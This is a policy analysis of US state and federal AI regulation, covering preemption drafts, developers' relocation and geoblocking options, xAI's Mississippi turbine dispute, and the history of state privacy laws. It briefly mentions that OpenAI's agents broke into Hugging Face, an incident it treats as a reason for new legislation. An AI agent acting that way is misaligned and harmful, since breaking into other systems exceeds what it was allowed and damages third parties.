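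The strongest reason to let states keep regulating AI may be that they act faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois enacted three frontier AI laws in just over nine months, each building on the last, while Congress enacted none. Bullock's main concern is that the draft would prevent stronger state laws between 2027 and 2029, when models will be more capable. State legislators interviewed in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) similarly objected to losing their power to respond.

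Supporters of the draft can reply that the Commerce Department could update definitions and standards by rule, without waiting for any legislature. States can be slow too. California's legislature left SB 53's incident definition unchanged after the Hugging Face attack. Still, when one state fails to act, the other 49 can, whereas under this draft states couldn't make up for a slow federal agency.

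### Money on both sides

The largest political committee in this debate is Leading the Future, which also campaigned against New York's RAISE Act. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz. In late 2025, an allied group announced a $10 million campaign for a national AI framework. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group Carson helped found that favours stronger safeguards.

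Carson's other group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements in Massachusetts just before the June draft came out, urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. She released the draft anyway. The spending shows how much AI companies disagree about the terms of regulation, but most of it goes to elections fought on many issues, so it is hard to connect the spending to any particular vote on preemption.

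### Proposals since the Hugging Face attack

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The proposal that went furthest on safety was still a draft. Senate negotiators wanted it to place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, based on Reuters reporting). Someone worried mainly about catastrophic risk might value the power to block a release more than all three state frontier laws, if the government was willing to use it.

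Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, also put forward a frontier AI framework. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the patchwork of state laws. Many Democrats would resist that condition.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed still stricter legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to the President, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it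 regulated.

It is unclear whether Amodei's plan would preempt state laws. His earlier remarks suggest that he would accept preemption as part of a strong federal law. According to *Don't Freeze State AI Laws Without Federal Standards*, Summify's automated summary of one of his recorded talks, he opposes a ten-year freeze on state laws with no federal plan but prefers a uniform federal standard that overrides state rules. The duties he listed in November don't depend on preemption, since a developer could submit to federal testing and still publish the documents SB 53 requires.

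### After the midterm elections

The June draft had poor prospects even before the elections. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers did not expect it to get out of committee. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release, saying that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Neither party's leaders had endorsed the sponsors' compromise.

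Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), a Lawfare analysis, argues that the elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump can veto a bill he considers too burdensome, and neither party will have 60 votes in the Senate. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, argued in June that preemption would need support from both parties (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Their new majorities give Democrats more bargaining power, and they are likely to demand more than the June draft offered.

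Republicans have one more chance to pass preemption before then. Congress is again finishing a defence bill, and by October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators could still add preemption to the final text, but they would need more support than they found in December 2025, when Republicans also controlled both houses and the President was publicly demanding a federal standard. Without a deal, the New York and Illinois frontier laws will start to take effect in January, as the new Congress convenes.

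## Where developers move and where they withdraw products

Without waiting for Congress, developers can change which state laws apply to them by moving part of the business or by withdrawing a product from a state whose law they dislike. Jurisdiction shopping includes several such moves, and a company that picks the wrong one can spend a lot of money and still be subject to the law it wanted to avoid.

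### What each move escapes

A company that relocates its staff or headquarters mainly escapes the old state's employment law. An engineer who moved from San Francisco to Austin could lose SB 53's whistleblower protection, because courts presume that California statutes don't apply outside the state. Moving has less effect on corporate tax, since California generally taxes companies according to how much they sell there. Executives who move to Texas gain more, because California's top income tax rate is 13.3 percent and Texas has no personal income tax.

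Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its directors and shareholders, so reincorporating in another state changes that law. Tesla moved its charter from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. The three frontier laws don't depend on where a developer is incorporated, so reincorporating wouldn't change whether they apply.

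Putting a data centre in another state changes which electricity, water and air pollution rules apply to it. SB 53's coverage doesn't depend on where the chips are. New York's act covers models developed partly in the state, but training elsewhere helps a developer only if it also keeps the model away from New York users.

Geoblocking lets a company avoid laws that apply when it offers something to a state's residents. The company gives up its revenue there, and some users get around the block with a VPN, which makes them appear to be somewhere else.

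A developer's choice of court can change who interprets a law, though not which law applies. X, the social network that Musk merged with xAI, rewrote its terms of service in 2024 to send users' disputes to courts in Texas, but such terms don't bind an attorney general. When X and xAI brought an antitrust suit against Apple and OpenAI in Fort Worth, the judge drily encouraged the companies to move their headquarters there. A developer has less choice when it challenges a state law, because it generally has to sue the state's officials in that state, as xAI did in Denver.

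### A developer with ties to five states

Suppose that in 2027 a company incorporated in Delaware has its offices in Texas and trains a frontier model in Tennessee. It earns $110 million a year from California, $60 million from New York and the rest of its $900 million from Texas and abroad.

| State | Connection | Main laws that apply | How to escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Offices, staff, customers | Employment law, the Texas AI act | Move out and stop selling there |
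| Tennessee | Data centre | Air, water and electricity rules | Train elsewhere |
| Delaware | Charter | Directors' duties | Reincorporate |
| California | Customers | SB 53, consumer protection, nuisance | Refuse Californian customers, and perhaps still argue in court |
| New York | Customers | The RAISE Act, consumer protection | Refuse New York customers and do no development there |

The company could move its offices to Florida, its charter to Nevada and its data centre to Mississippi and still owe every duty under the California and New York frontier laws. To have a good chance of escaping SB 53, it would have to give up $110 million a year. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so fines would cost as much as leaving only if the company committed at least 110 violations a year. If it left both states, it would still have $730 million in revenue, well above the $500 million threshold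 for a large frontier developer, and any other state that copied SB 53 could treat it as one.

The company also fits the act's definitions in Illinois, although it sells nothing in the state, which would struggle to enforce the act's duties against it.

### When one jurisdiction's rules spread

If companies can't easily leave a place, they may end up following its rules everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels Effect after the European Union's influence on global business. The article *AI regulation* describes it as one of four outcomes of competition between regulators. The others are separate local regimes, international harmonisation and a fragmented internet. Bradford gives five conditions for the Brussels Effect, and frontier models meet some of them much better than others.

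The first factor is market size. California has about 39 million people, and California, New York and Illinois together have about 72 million, a fifth of the country. A company that sells subscriptions to the public can't ignore that many customers, though one that relies on a few large government contracts could.

The second condition is regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise and powers to enforce a rule. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* treats this as a particular strength of the EU, more important than market size alone. California has less of it, since it can't make xAI improve a thin safety framework.

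Third, the rules have to be strict. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that EU rules can't spread unless they are stricter than other places' rules on at least some points. The same is true of individual provisions in state laws. Developers that sell nationally will probably meet New York's 72-hour incident deadline and, from 2028, hire auditors to comply with Illinois law, so the first state to pass a frontier law no longer sets the standard on either point. State rules also compete with Europe's. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state law by following international and federal frameworks (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

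The fourth condition is that the rule's targets can't move. Capital goes elsewhere if regulation becomes burdensome, but most consumers stay where they are. A rule covering people who use chatbots in California therefore meets this condition, unlike a rule covering data centres.

Fifth, the product has to be hard to split between markets. Training meets this condition almost perfectly, because a developer can't change its training data for California alone. A published safety framework is also hard to split, because anyone can read it. But a developer can easily confine an image filter, or a reminder that a chatbot isn't human, to one state.

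The theory predicts that a demanding rule about training would spread quickly across the country, but the three frontier laws let developers choose their training methods. California's influence has come at least as much from legislators elsewhere copying its text as from the process the theory describes.

### Threats to leave California

OpenAI (2024) told Senator Wiener that SB 1047 would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". Its letter also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". A company could not have avoided the bill by incorporating elsewhere, but it might have done so by withholding a model and giving up its largest state market. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the talk of companies leaving a "tired argument" because the bill would cover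 companies that served Californians, wherever they had their headquarters.

The industry's own complaints support Wiener on this point. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) objects that state AI bills burden small developers "with no ties to those states". If that is true, a developer can't avoid the burden by cutting its ties to a state.

OpenAI took one practical step during the dispute, pausing talks about expanding its San Francisco offices, according to an anonymous source familiar with its property plans whom NDTV cited. The pause didn't last. Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025) put the company's space in the city's Mission Bay district at nearly 800,000 square feet, including 315,000 added in 2024. The expansion doesn't prove that OpenAI was bluffing about leaving, since Newsom's veto of the bill removed its reason to go.

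SB 53 was signed into law, so it tests whether state regulation drives AI developers away, though the test is an easy one because the law requires so little. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco after it took effect, and OpenAI later asked for a stricter version.

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had talked about moving out of California if the state obstructed their plan to restructure the company. This was the most serious reported discussion of leaving, and it had little to do with AI safety law. About $19 billion in funding depended on the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI told the San Francisco Chronicle that it had "no plans to leave".

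Leaving California probably would not have freed OpenAI from Attorney General Bonta's investigation into whether the restructuring broke charitable trust law, because its assets had built up in the state under a nonprofit. OpenAI already had a Delaware charter, and its lawyers had raised that point. OpenAI's (2025) letter to Bonta mentions disputes over the scope of his authority, the internal affairs doctrine and the choice between California and Delaware law. Delaware's attorney general was also reviewing the plan, so OpenAI faced two regulators whichever law applied. *OpenAI denies that it's weighing a 'last-ditch' California exit amid regulatory pressure* (Loizos, 2025) also notes that a move would be hard because so many AI researchers live in San Francisco.

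When California Attorney General Rob Bonta let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead in October 2025, he said the company had committed to remain in the state. California has no similar leverage over a developer that was never a charity.

Elon Musk announced in 2024 that SpaceX and X would move their headquarters to Texas, but the California law he blamed was about gender identity in schools, not AI. His AI company, xAI, has fought state AI laws in court harder than any other developer. Yet when the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI over pollution in April 2026, it still listed the company's main place of business as California.

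### Colorado and the missing measurements

The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* also records similar warnings about Colorado's 2024 act, but nobody can test them because the act never took effect. The replacement law covers Colorado residents who apply for jobs and anyone whose access to an opportunity in Colorado is evaluated by a company doing business there. A Denver employer that moved its personnel office to Utah would still have to comply when it hired in Denver.

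Start-ups are more likely than large developers to change their plans because of a state law, since they have less money for lawyers. *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork*, by the start-up lobby group Engine, recounts that Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, gave this reason when he vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in 2025, and that Connecticut's chief innovation officer warned legislators of a "chilling effect". In its *Startup News Digest 05/15/26* (2026), Engine compares AI rules to state privacy laws and says that complying with each of those laws can cost a start-up thousands of dollars. That is a real cost for a company with five employees, but the estimate comes from a lobby group, concerns a different kind of law, and doesn't show how many start-ups moved, closed or never opened.

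A proper study would compare states over time. Suppose AI job postings grew by 10 percent in a state in the year after it passed an AI law, and by 16 percent in similar states without one. The law's estimated effect would be a loss of six percentage points, if the states would otherwise have grown at the same rate. That is hard to assume during an AI boom, when one new data centre or a change in tax policy can outweigh the effect of a law. SB 53 is even harder to study, because it covers a handful of companies and has been in force for less than a year.

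Raw counts of laws are a poor measure of how heavily a state regulates AI. UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?* finds that Texas, Maryland and Georgia passed the most AI legislation over five years, 43 laws between them, and that California isn't in the top ten. S&P Global, counting laws aimed directly at AI, puts both Texas and California among the top four. Texas has passed more AI laws than most states on either count, and it still attracts AI investment. OpenAI's Stargate data centre project started in Abilene, where land and power were available. This suggests that AI laws alone don't drive companies away, though Texas's laws are mild and its low taxes and energy supply would attract companies anyway. Preliminary results from UC Davis also show that a state is more likely to pass an AI law when its neighbours have, so a company that moves to a neighbouring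 state to avoid a law may later face one there too.

### xAI on the Tennessee–Mississippi line

xAI's site near Memphis is the clearest case of a developer choosing between states, and it did so for electricity. Its Colossus 2 data centre, which runs the chatbot Grok, is in Tennessee. The gas turbines that power it are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) describes xAI as a Nevada corporation whose subsidiary MZX Tech, the owner of the turbine site, is a Wyoming company with its main office in Texas. With xAI's California office, six states have some connection to one power plant.

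In July 2025 an xAI executive wrote to Mississippi's environmental regulator about the company's plans. Four days later the regulator replied that turbines that stayed on trailers and left within 12 months were "mobile sources" and needed no air permit. By December the company had brought in 27. The NAACP, which sued in April 2026, estimates that these could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the level at which federal law requires a permit for a new major source. By mid-July 2026 the site had 69 temporary turbines, and the outputs listed in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) add up to about 1.7 gigawatts.

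In that order, the state agreed that the company had broken no Mississippi permit rule. The state set retirement dates for all 69 turbines but let 13 of them run past their 12 months because the permanent turbines were late. In SpaceXSI's *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* (2026), the company, now part of SpaceX, promises to remove every temporary turbine by July 2027 and replace them with a 1.2-gigawatt plant. Mississippi granted a permit for the plant in March 2026.

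Under the Clean Air Act, Mississippi writes its own plan for meeting minimum national standards, but once the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves the plan, private groups can enforce it in federal court. Federal rules treat a turbine as stationary if it doesn't propel itself while working, even when it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". On October 30 Judge Debra Brown ruled that xAI's turbines in Southaven weren't exempt as mobile sources and that Mississippi's opinion didn't bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Mississippi had argued that the suit threatened its power to regulate its own environment (Hardiman, *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk's Southaven turbines*). The Justice Department also tried to end the case, but the court found no reading of the act that would let the government do so,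 according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a press release from Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP.

The case is at an early stage. If the NAACP wins, penalties could reach $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for one violation that lasted a year. A developer in a hurry might be willing to pay that for a year of extra computing power.

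xAI didn't choose Mississippi to escape strict regulation in Tennessee. E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* reports that the company's first Memphis site ran more than 30 turbines for over a year before it received a permit on the Tennessee side. The same groups are challenging that permit. Neither site exempts xAI from SB 53, and the company still publishes a framework under that law. The dispute is evidence about permits and power supply and shouldn't be counted as flight from AI regulation.

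The Mississippi case shows how much leeway a friendly state regulator can give a company even when federal law sets a minimum standard. Tennesseans breathe the emissions from a plant that Mississippi approved, and the Clean Air Act let a group with members in both states sue. The frontier AI laws give the public no comparable right to enforce developers' safety duties. If a state interpreted those duties as leniently as Mississippi interpreted its air rules, outsiders would have a much harder time challenging it.

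### Features and sites that companies switched off

Companies withdraw single features from a state far more readily than they relocate. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires consent before a company collects data such as face geometry, and lets people sue for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. A company that scanned a million Illinois users without proper consent could owe at least $1 billion. Facebook settled a lawsuit under the act for $650 million. Texas has a similar law that its attorney general enforces.

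In 2018 Google left Illinois and Texas out of a feature that matched users' selfies with faces in famous paintings. Meta turned off some face filters in both states in 2022. It said the filters weren't facial recognition and that it planned to bring them back with a consent screen. Sony doesn't sell its robot dog, which recognises faces, in Illinois. All three companies kept doing other business in the affected states, so they gave up little revenue to avoid a large liability. A frontier developer that left California would lose far more revenue and avoid a much smaller liability.

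Some websites have blocked visitors from states that require them to check users' ages. Pornhub began blocking visitors from Utah in 2023 and has since blocked well over a dozen states. It stayed in Louisiana, where residents could prove their age with a state digital ID, and its owner said traffic there fell by about 80 percent. The social network Bluesky blocked Mississippi in August 2025 because the state's law would have required it to check every user's age and threatened fines of up to $10,000 per user. Bluesky had a small staff and said it couldn't afford the system. A small company whose users don't pay can leave a state of three million people much more easily than OpenAI can leave California.

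AI companies have restricted features both by location and nationwide. In January 2026, after the outcry over sexualised pictures made with Grok, X said it would block the tool from generating images of real people in underwear or bikinis where such images were illegal. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company that faced lawsuits over harm to teenagers, instead ended open-ended chats for all users under 18 in November 2025. A single national rule made sense for Character.AI because several states were moving toward similar restrictions and families could sue it anywhere.

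Geoblocks sort people by the apparent location of their devices, but a law may apply based on something else. The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive to Anthropic was based on nationality, and Anthropic had to switch off its models for everyone. State laws that protect residents raise a milder version of the problem, because a Californian on holiday in Nevada is still a California resident.

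### AI products held back from Europe

Europe has more examples of developers withdrawing or delaying whole AI products. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in March 2023 after the country's privacy regulator objected to its handling of personal data, and restored it four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check. Google launched its Bard chatbot in 180 countries that May but didn't launch it in the EU until July. Apple withheld its AI features from European iPhones for months, blaming the EU's competition rules for large platforms.

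Most of these delays ended with the product's release, sometimes with changes the regulator wanted, but Meta's lasted. In 2024 the company said it would keep its models that handle images out of the EU, and it wrote the exclusion into their licences. Anyone can download the models' weights, so only the licence bars developers in the EU from using them.

Privacy and competition law caused these delays more than AI safety law did, so the delays are weak evidence about how developers would respond to a frontier safety rule. They do show that large companies will withhold a product from a market bigger than California when they think the legal risk is high enough, and that the companies usually release it there later.

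### Geoblocking a law about training

Whether a developer can avoid a state's AI duties by blocking access there depends on what triggers each duty. Blocking a chatbot in California can avoid duties triggered by offering it there, but not those triggered by training the model.

| Duty | Trigger | Effect of blocking the state's customers |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot reminders | A conversation with someone in the state | Removes the duty |
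| SB 53 transparency report | Release of a frontier model, with no place specified | Duty remains on paper, but is harder to enforce |
| SB 53 framework | Being a large frontier developer | Same |
| SB 53 internal-use summaries | Assessments of risk from the developer's own use | None if the staff are in California |
| RAISE Act duties | A model developed, deployed or operating partly in New York | Removes them only if nobody develops or runs it there |

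A geoblock is nearly useless to OpenAI and Anthropic against SB 53, because their San Francisco employees build and use the models. It would work better for the company in Texas, since it would remove California's best argument for jurisdiction. But that company would also have to track where its employees work and where its customers' products are used. If one engineer worked from Brooklyn, the model might count as partly developed in New York. The model might also count as operating there if a business customer in Ohio built it into an app for New Yorkers.

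A geoblock also does not prevent a developer's models from accidentally causing harm in the blocked state. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York, and the break-in did not involve a sale to a New Yorker. If a developer's models damage a company in a state the developer has blocked, the company can still try to sue there, and general negligence or nuisance law may apply regardless of the developer's terms of service.

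The EU's AI Act imposes duties about training, such as having a copyright policy, on developers that place a model on the European market. A developer can avoid those duties by staying out of that market, but not by training the model elsewhere. If states wrote their laws the same way, developers would have a lawful way to avoid the duties, which SB 53 doesn't clearly offer. It would also address much of the complaint that states are regulating conduct beyond their borders.

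A rule that applied only to training inside the state would be the easiest to avoid, because a developer could rent computers elsewhere and keep all its customers. The start-up lobby's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* describes a state measure that treats some core training decisions as a felony, and calls it "the most aggressive line any legislature has drawn". Developers could avoid such a law in the same way if it reached only training runs in the state.

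## State privacy laws

States regulated personal data before they regulated AI, and the arguments have been much the same. California went first, other states adopted a milder version, and companies asked Congress for a single national law, which it hasn't passed. Eight years of experience with these laws offer evidence on whether companies obey state rules, whether they extend them to customers elsewhere, and how much the differences between states cost.

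### From California to Virginia

In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, collected enough signatures to put a privacy law on California's ballot. Legislators passed the California Consumer Privacy Act within about a week that June, and in return Mactaggart withdrew the ballot measure. Since January 2020 Californians have been able to find out what personal data a business holds about them, have it deleted, and stop its sale. They can sue only over certain data breaches, for $100 to $750 each, and the state enforces the rest of the act. Voters strengthened the act in 2020 and created an agency to enforce it.

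Virginia passed the second general privacy law in 2021. It gives people rights similar to those in California but restricts businesses less. It counts a transfer of data as a sale only if money changes hands, while California also counts exchanges for other benefits. Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give a company 30 days to fix the problem. Virginia was stricter in one respect, requiring companies to get consent before using sensitive data such as health information.

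Most later states followed Virginia. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, counts 24 states with general privacy laws, up from 20 at the start of the year. CodaMail's *US State Privacy Laws* (2026) explains that some lists have only 23 because they omit Florida, whose law covers only companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. No state passed a general privacy law in 2025. Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) finds that the four newest laws, in Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont, also generally follow Virginia's approach. They take effect between January 2027 and January 2028.

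### The lobbying behind the Virginia model

The Virginia text began as a bill in Washington State. After California acted, lobbyists for companies including Amazon, Comcast and Microsoft pushed to weaken the bill, which failed in 2019. An Amazon lobbyist then gave a bill based on the Washington bill to the Virginia legislator who sponsored the 2021 law, according to *State of Privacy 2025* (2025), a report by the advocacy groups EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund. The report also cites the news site The Markup, which counted 445 lobbyists and firms working for large technology companies and their allies in 31 states that considered privacy bills in 2021 and 2022.

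In 2023, Kentucky state senator Whitney Westerfield, a Republican, got a privacy bill through the Senate that was stronger than the Virginia-style law the state later enacted. He told a Vermont hearing in 2024 that Kentucky's chamber of commerce, informed by companies such as Amazon and AT&T, had demanded that his bill not advance.

The evidence about Virginia is strong because it concerns who supplied the text. The lobbyist count shows only that lobbyists were present, and some of these states might have chosen a business-friendly law without them.

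### How strict the later laws are

EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund scored 19 state laws on features such as limits on collecting data, protection of sensitive data, and enforcement.

| Grade | States and scores |
|---|---|
| B | California 69, Maryland 52 |
| C | Colorado 42, New Jersey 36, Minnesota 34, Oregon 31, Delaware 30 |
| D | Connecticut 22, New Hampshire 22, Montana 20 |
| F | Rhode Island 18, Texas 15, Kentucky 14, Nebraska 14, Indiana 11, Virginia 11, Utah 6, Tennessee 6, Iowa 4 |

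The grades reflect what two consumer groups want from a privacy law, including the right to sue. A business group would score the same laws differently, but the ranking is still useful for comparing states. Of the 17 states that passed privacy laws after Virginia, 13 scored higher than Virginia and three scored lower. But the median score was only 20, so the typical law scored much closer to Virginia's than to California's.

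States have also tightened their existing laws. Maryland's 2024 act lets companies collect only the data reasonably necessary for the product a customer asked for, and bans the sale of sensitive data. In most states a company can collect whatever suits the purposes it has disclosed, which Connecticut's attorney general called an "exploitable standard". Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) reports that Virginia banned the sale of precise location data from July 2026, Connecticut passed a similar ban, and New Jersey banned all sales of sensitive data.

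The right to sue remains the hardest provision to pass. Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, vetoed a 2024 bill that included it. In June 2026 the Massachusetts House voted 146 to 0 for a bill that would allow private suits in some cases (WBUR, *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill*, 2026). In October, Suresh was still urging legislators to include the right in a future law (*To maximize consumer protection*, 2026).

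### Why the federal bills of 2022 and 2024 failed

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act came closer to passing than any other comprehensive federal privacy bill. A House committee approved it 53 to 2 in July 2022. The bill would have preempted most state privacy laws, as Republicans wanted, and included the limits on data collection, civil rights protections and right for individuals to sue that Democrats wanted.

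Both parts of the compromise drew opposition. Nancy Pelosi, the House speaker and a Californian, objected that the bill did not guarantee the protections her state's law already gave, and it never reached a vote of the full House. The US Chamber of Commerce opposed the right to sue, while Maria Cantwell, who chaired the responsible Senate committee, thought the bill's enforcement provisions were too weak.

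The right to sue in the 2022 bill was already a compromise. People could have recovered their actual losses and asked for a court order, but not collected a fixed sum for each violation. Each person seeking money would have had to prove a loss, and losses from privacy violations are often small or hard to prove. Illinois's biometric law is so expensive to violate because it provides fixed sums.

Cantwell and the Republican chair of the House committee, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, tried again in 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act, which also combined preemption with a right to sue. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) later complained that the bill would have preempted only what the federal law "covered", and wanted stronger wording. House Republican leaders disliked the right to sue. The sponsors then dropped the civil rights provisions, which lost them support from civil rights groups,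 and the committee cancelled its vote that June. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund blame the delay on the dispute over discrimination, so disagreements over preemption and the right to sue don't explain the whole failure.

### The 2026 House bill

House Republicans wrote the next bill, the SECURE Data Act, without Democrats, and John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced it on April 22, 2026. It would let people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale, and require companies to get consent before processing sensitive data. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *U.S. House Committee Releases SECURE Data Act* (2026), it would cover businesses that handle the data of more than 200,000 people a year and have at least $25 million in revenue, along with smaller ones that earn much of their revenue from selling data.

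The bill contains no right to sue. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce it, but only after giving a company 45 days to fix the problem. Fitzgerald (2026) pointed out in *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* that a company that secretly sold people's locations could escape any penalty by stopping within 45 days, although buyers would already have the data.

The bill would preempt any state law that "relates to" its provisions, much like the airline statute that defeated state consumer claims in *Morales*. Fitzgerald, deputy director of the privacy group EPIC, expects it to displace state laws including 22 general privacy laws, the data breach notification laws of all 50 states, and Colorado's AI Act. She opposes the bill, and courts might read the clause more narrowly than she does. She doesn't list the frontier laws, which regulate dangerous models rather than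 personal data.

EPIC had supported the 2022 and 2024 bills, despite disliking their preemption clauses, because it thought their rules were stronger than most state laws. Fitzgerald called this bill "worse than no federal privacy law at all". One of her examples is a browser setting that signals to every website a person visits not to sell their data. Twelve states require companies to honour such signals, which protects about 80 million people. The federal bill would replace these requirements with a study of whether the signals are feasible.

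Supporters have a good argument that a federal law would give new rights to residents of the 26 states without a general privacy law. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the subcommittee, said at a June hearing that Americans' protection "depends entirely on which state they're in". But Congress could grant those rights without cancelling stronger ones in Maryland or California. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that two Republicans also had doubts. Kat Cammack wanted companies to ask before sharing anyone's data, and Cliff Bentz said he often clicks "yes" without reading.

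By September 2026, members of this Congress had made 49 privacy proposals. Two had become law, one on intimate images and one on homebuyers' data, according to *Federal privacy legislation in 2026*, an article by Captain Compliance, which sells compliance services. The SECURE Data Act will expire when the new Congress meets in January, and Democrats will then control the committee that would consider any replacement.

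### Federal floors in health and financial privacy

Congress has usually legislated on privacy one industry at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025) finds that Congress has largely left state laws in place. The federal health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, override a contrary state law only if it protects patients less. California's medical privacy law lets patients sue, which HIPAA does not, and hospitals there follow both.

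The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 lets banks share customers' data with unrelated companies unless the customer objects. California requires banks to get the customer's consent first, and the federal act permits this stricter rule. A companion to the House privacy bill would amend the act as part of an effort to create a "uniform national framework", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Data Privacy in the 119th Congress*.

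The Fair Credit Reporting Act is only partly a federal floor, though Fitzgerald lists it as one. The National Consumer Law Center's *What CFPB's Recent FCRA Preemption Guidance Gets Wrong* explains that some sections of the act set a floor while others block state rules on the same subject. In 2008, a federal appeals court held that one of the blocking sections preempted part of California's restrictions on how banks share data with their affiliates. A bank in California therefore faces a federal floor when it shares data with unaffiliated companies and, for some data, a federal ceiling when it shares with affiliates.

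Fitzgerald notes that the federal floors have not led to a wave of differing state laws. If that is right, a strong enough floor can give businesses much of the uniformity they want from a ceiling, because states have less reason to legislate.

### Do companies honour the rights?

Researchers have tested people's right to opt out of the sale of their data more than any other privacy right, because they can see from outside whether a company offers it. In 2020 Consumer Reports had 543 Californians send requests to more than 200 data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal data. On 42.5 percent of the sites, at least one of three testers couldn't find the required opt-out link. About 46 percent of the time, testers who made a request were left waiting or unsure whether it had worked. California's privacy act was new at the time, and brokers have more reason than most companies to make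 opting out difficult.

In experiments with 4,357 people, Sean O'Connor and colleagues (2021) found that fewer people opted out of the sale of their data when the choice was behind a link, when the design steered them towards the other option, or when they had to fill in a form. This was also true of people who were uncomfortable with the sale. A company can therefore offer the right to opt out but design the process so that fewer people use it.

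Browser signals avoid this problem by making the request automatic, but they work only if companies obey them. In 2025 Consumer Reports and researchers at Wesleyan University visited 40 online retailers with the signal switched on, then looked for advertisements based on those visits. Twelve retailers appeared to have ignored the signal. The sample was small, and the advertisements are indirect evidence that a retailer sold data, but 30 percent is a high rate of apparent noncompliance with an automatic legal request five years after the act took effect.

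### Do companies extend the rights to other states?

Privacy law is a direct test of the Brussels Effect, and the results are mixed. Microsoft announced in 2019 that it would give California's rights to all its American customers. In 2020, Facebook introduced a setting that limited its use of data from businesses' sites and apps, but only for people in California. Extending California's rights to all Americans would have cost Facebook far more than Microsoft, because Facebook depends on targeted advertising while Microsoft earns most of its money from software and cloud services.

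Van Tran and colleagues (2024) visited websites from several states over time to check for California's opt-out link. Some sites, but not all, showed it in every state tested, and some had added it before they had to. Many sites covered by the act offered Californians no way to opt out.

Data breach notification laws are a clearer case of one state's rule spreading. In 2003, California became the first state to require companies to tell people when their data had been stolen. The data broker ChoicePoint discovered in the autumn of 2004 that criminals had obtained people's records, and in February 2005 it notified about 35,000 Californians. After attorneys general in other states protested, the company notified about 110,000 people outside California. Many states soon passed laws like California's, and Alabama became the last to do so in 2018.

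### Did breach notification reduce identity theft?

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, 2011) compares changes in identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 between states that had adopted a disclosure law and states that had not. The comparison is possible because states adopted these laws at different times. It controls for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends.

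"Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?" (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that state breach notification laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. The laws may have this effect because people who receive a notice can watch their accounts, and because companies may protect data better to avoid sending one.

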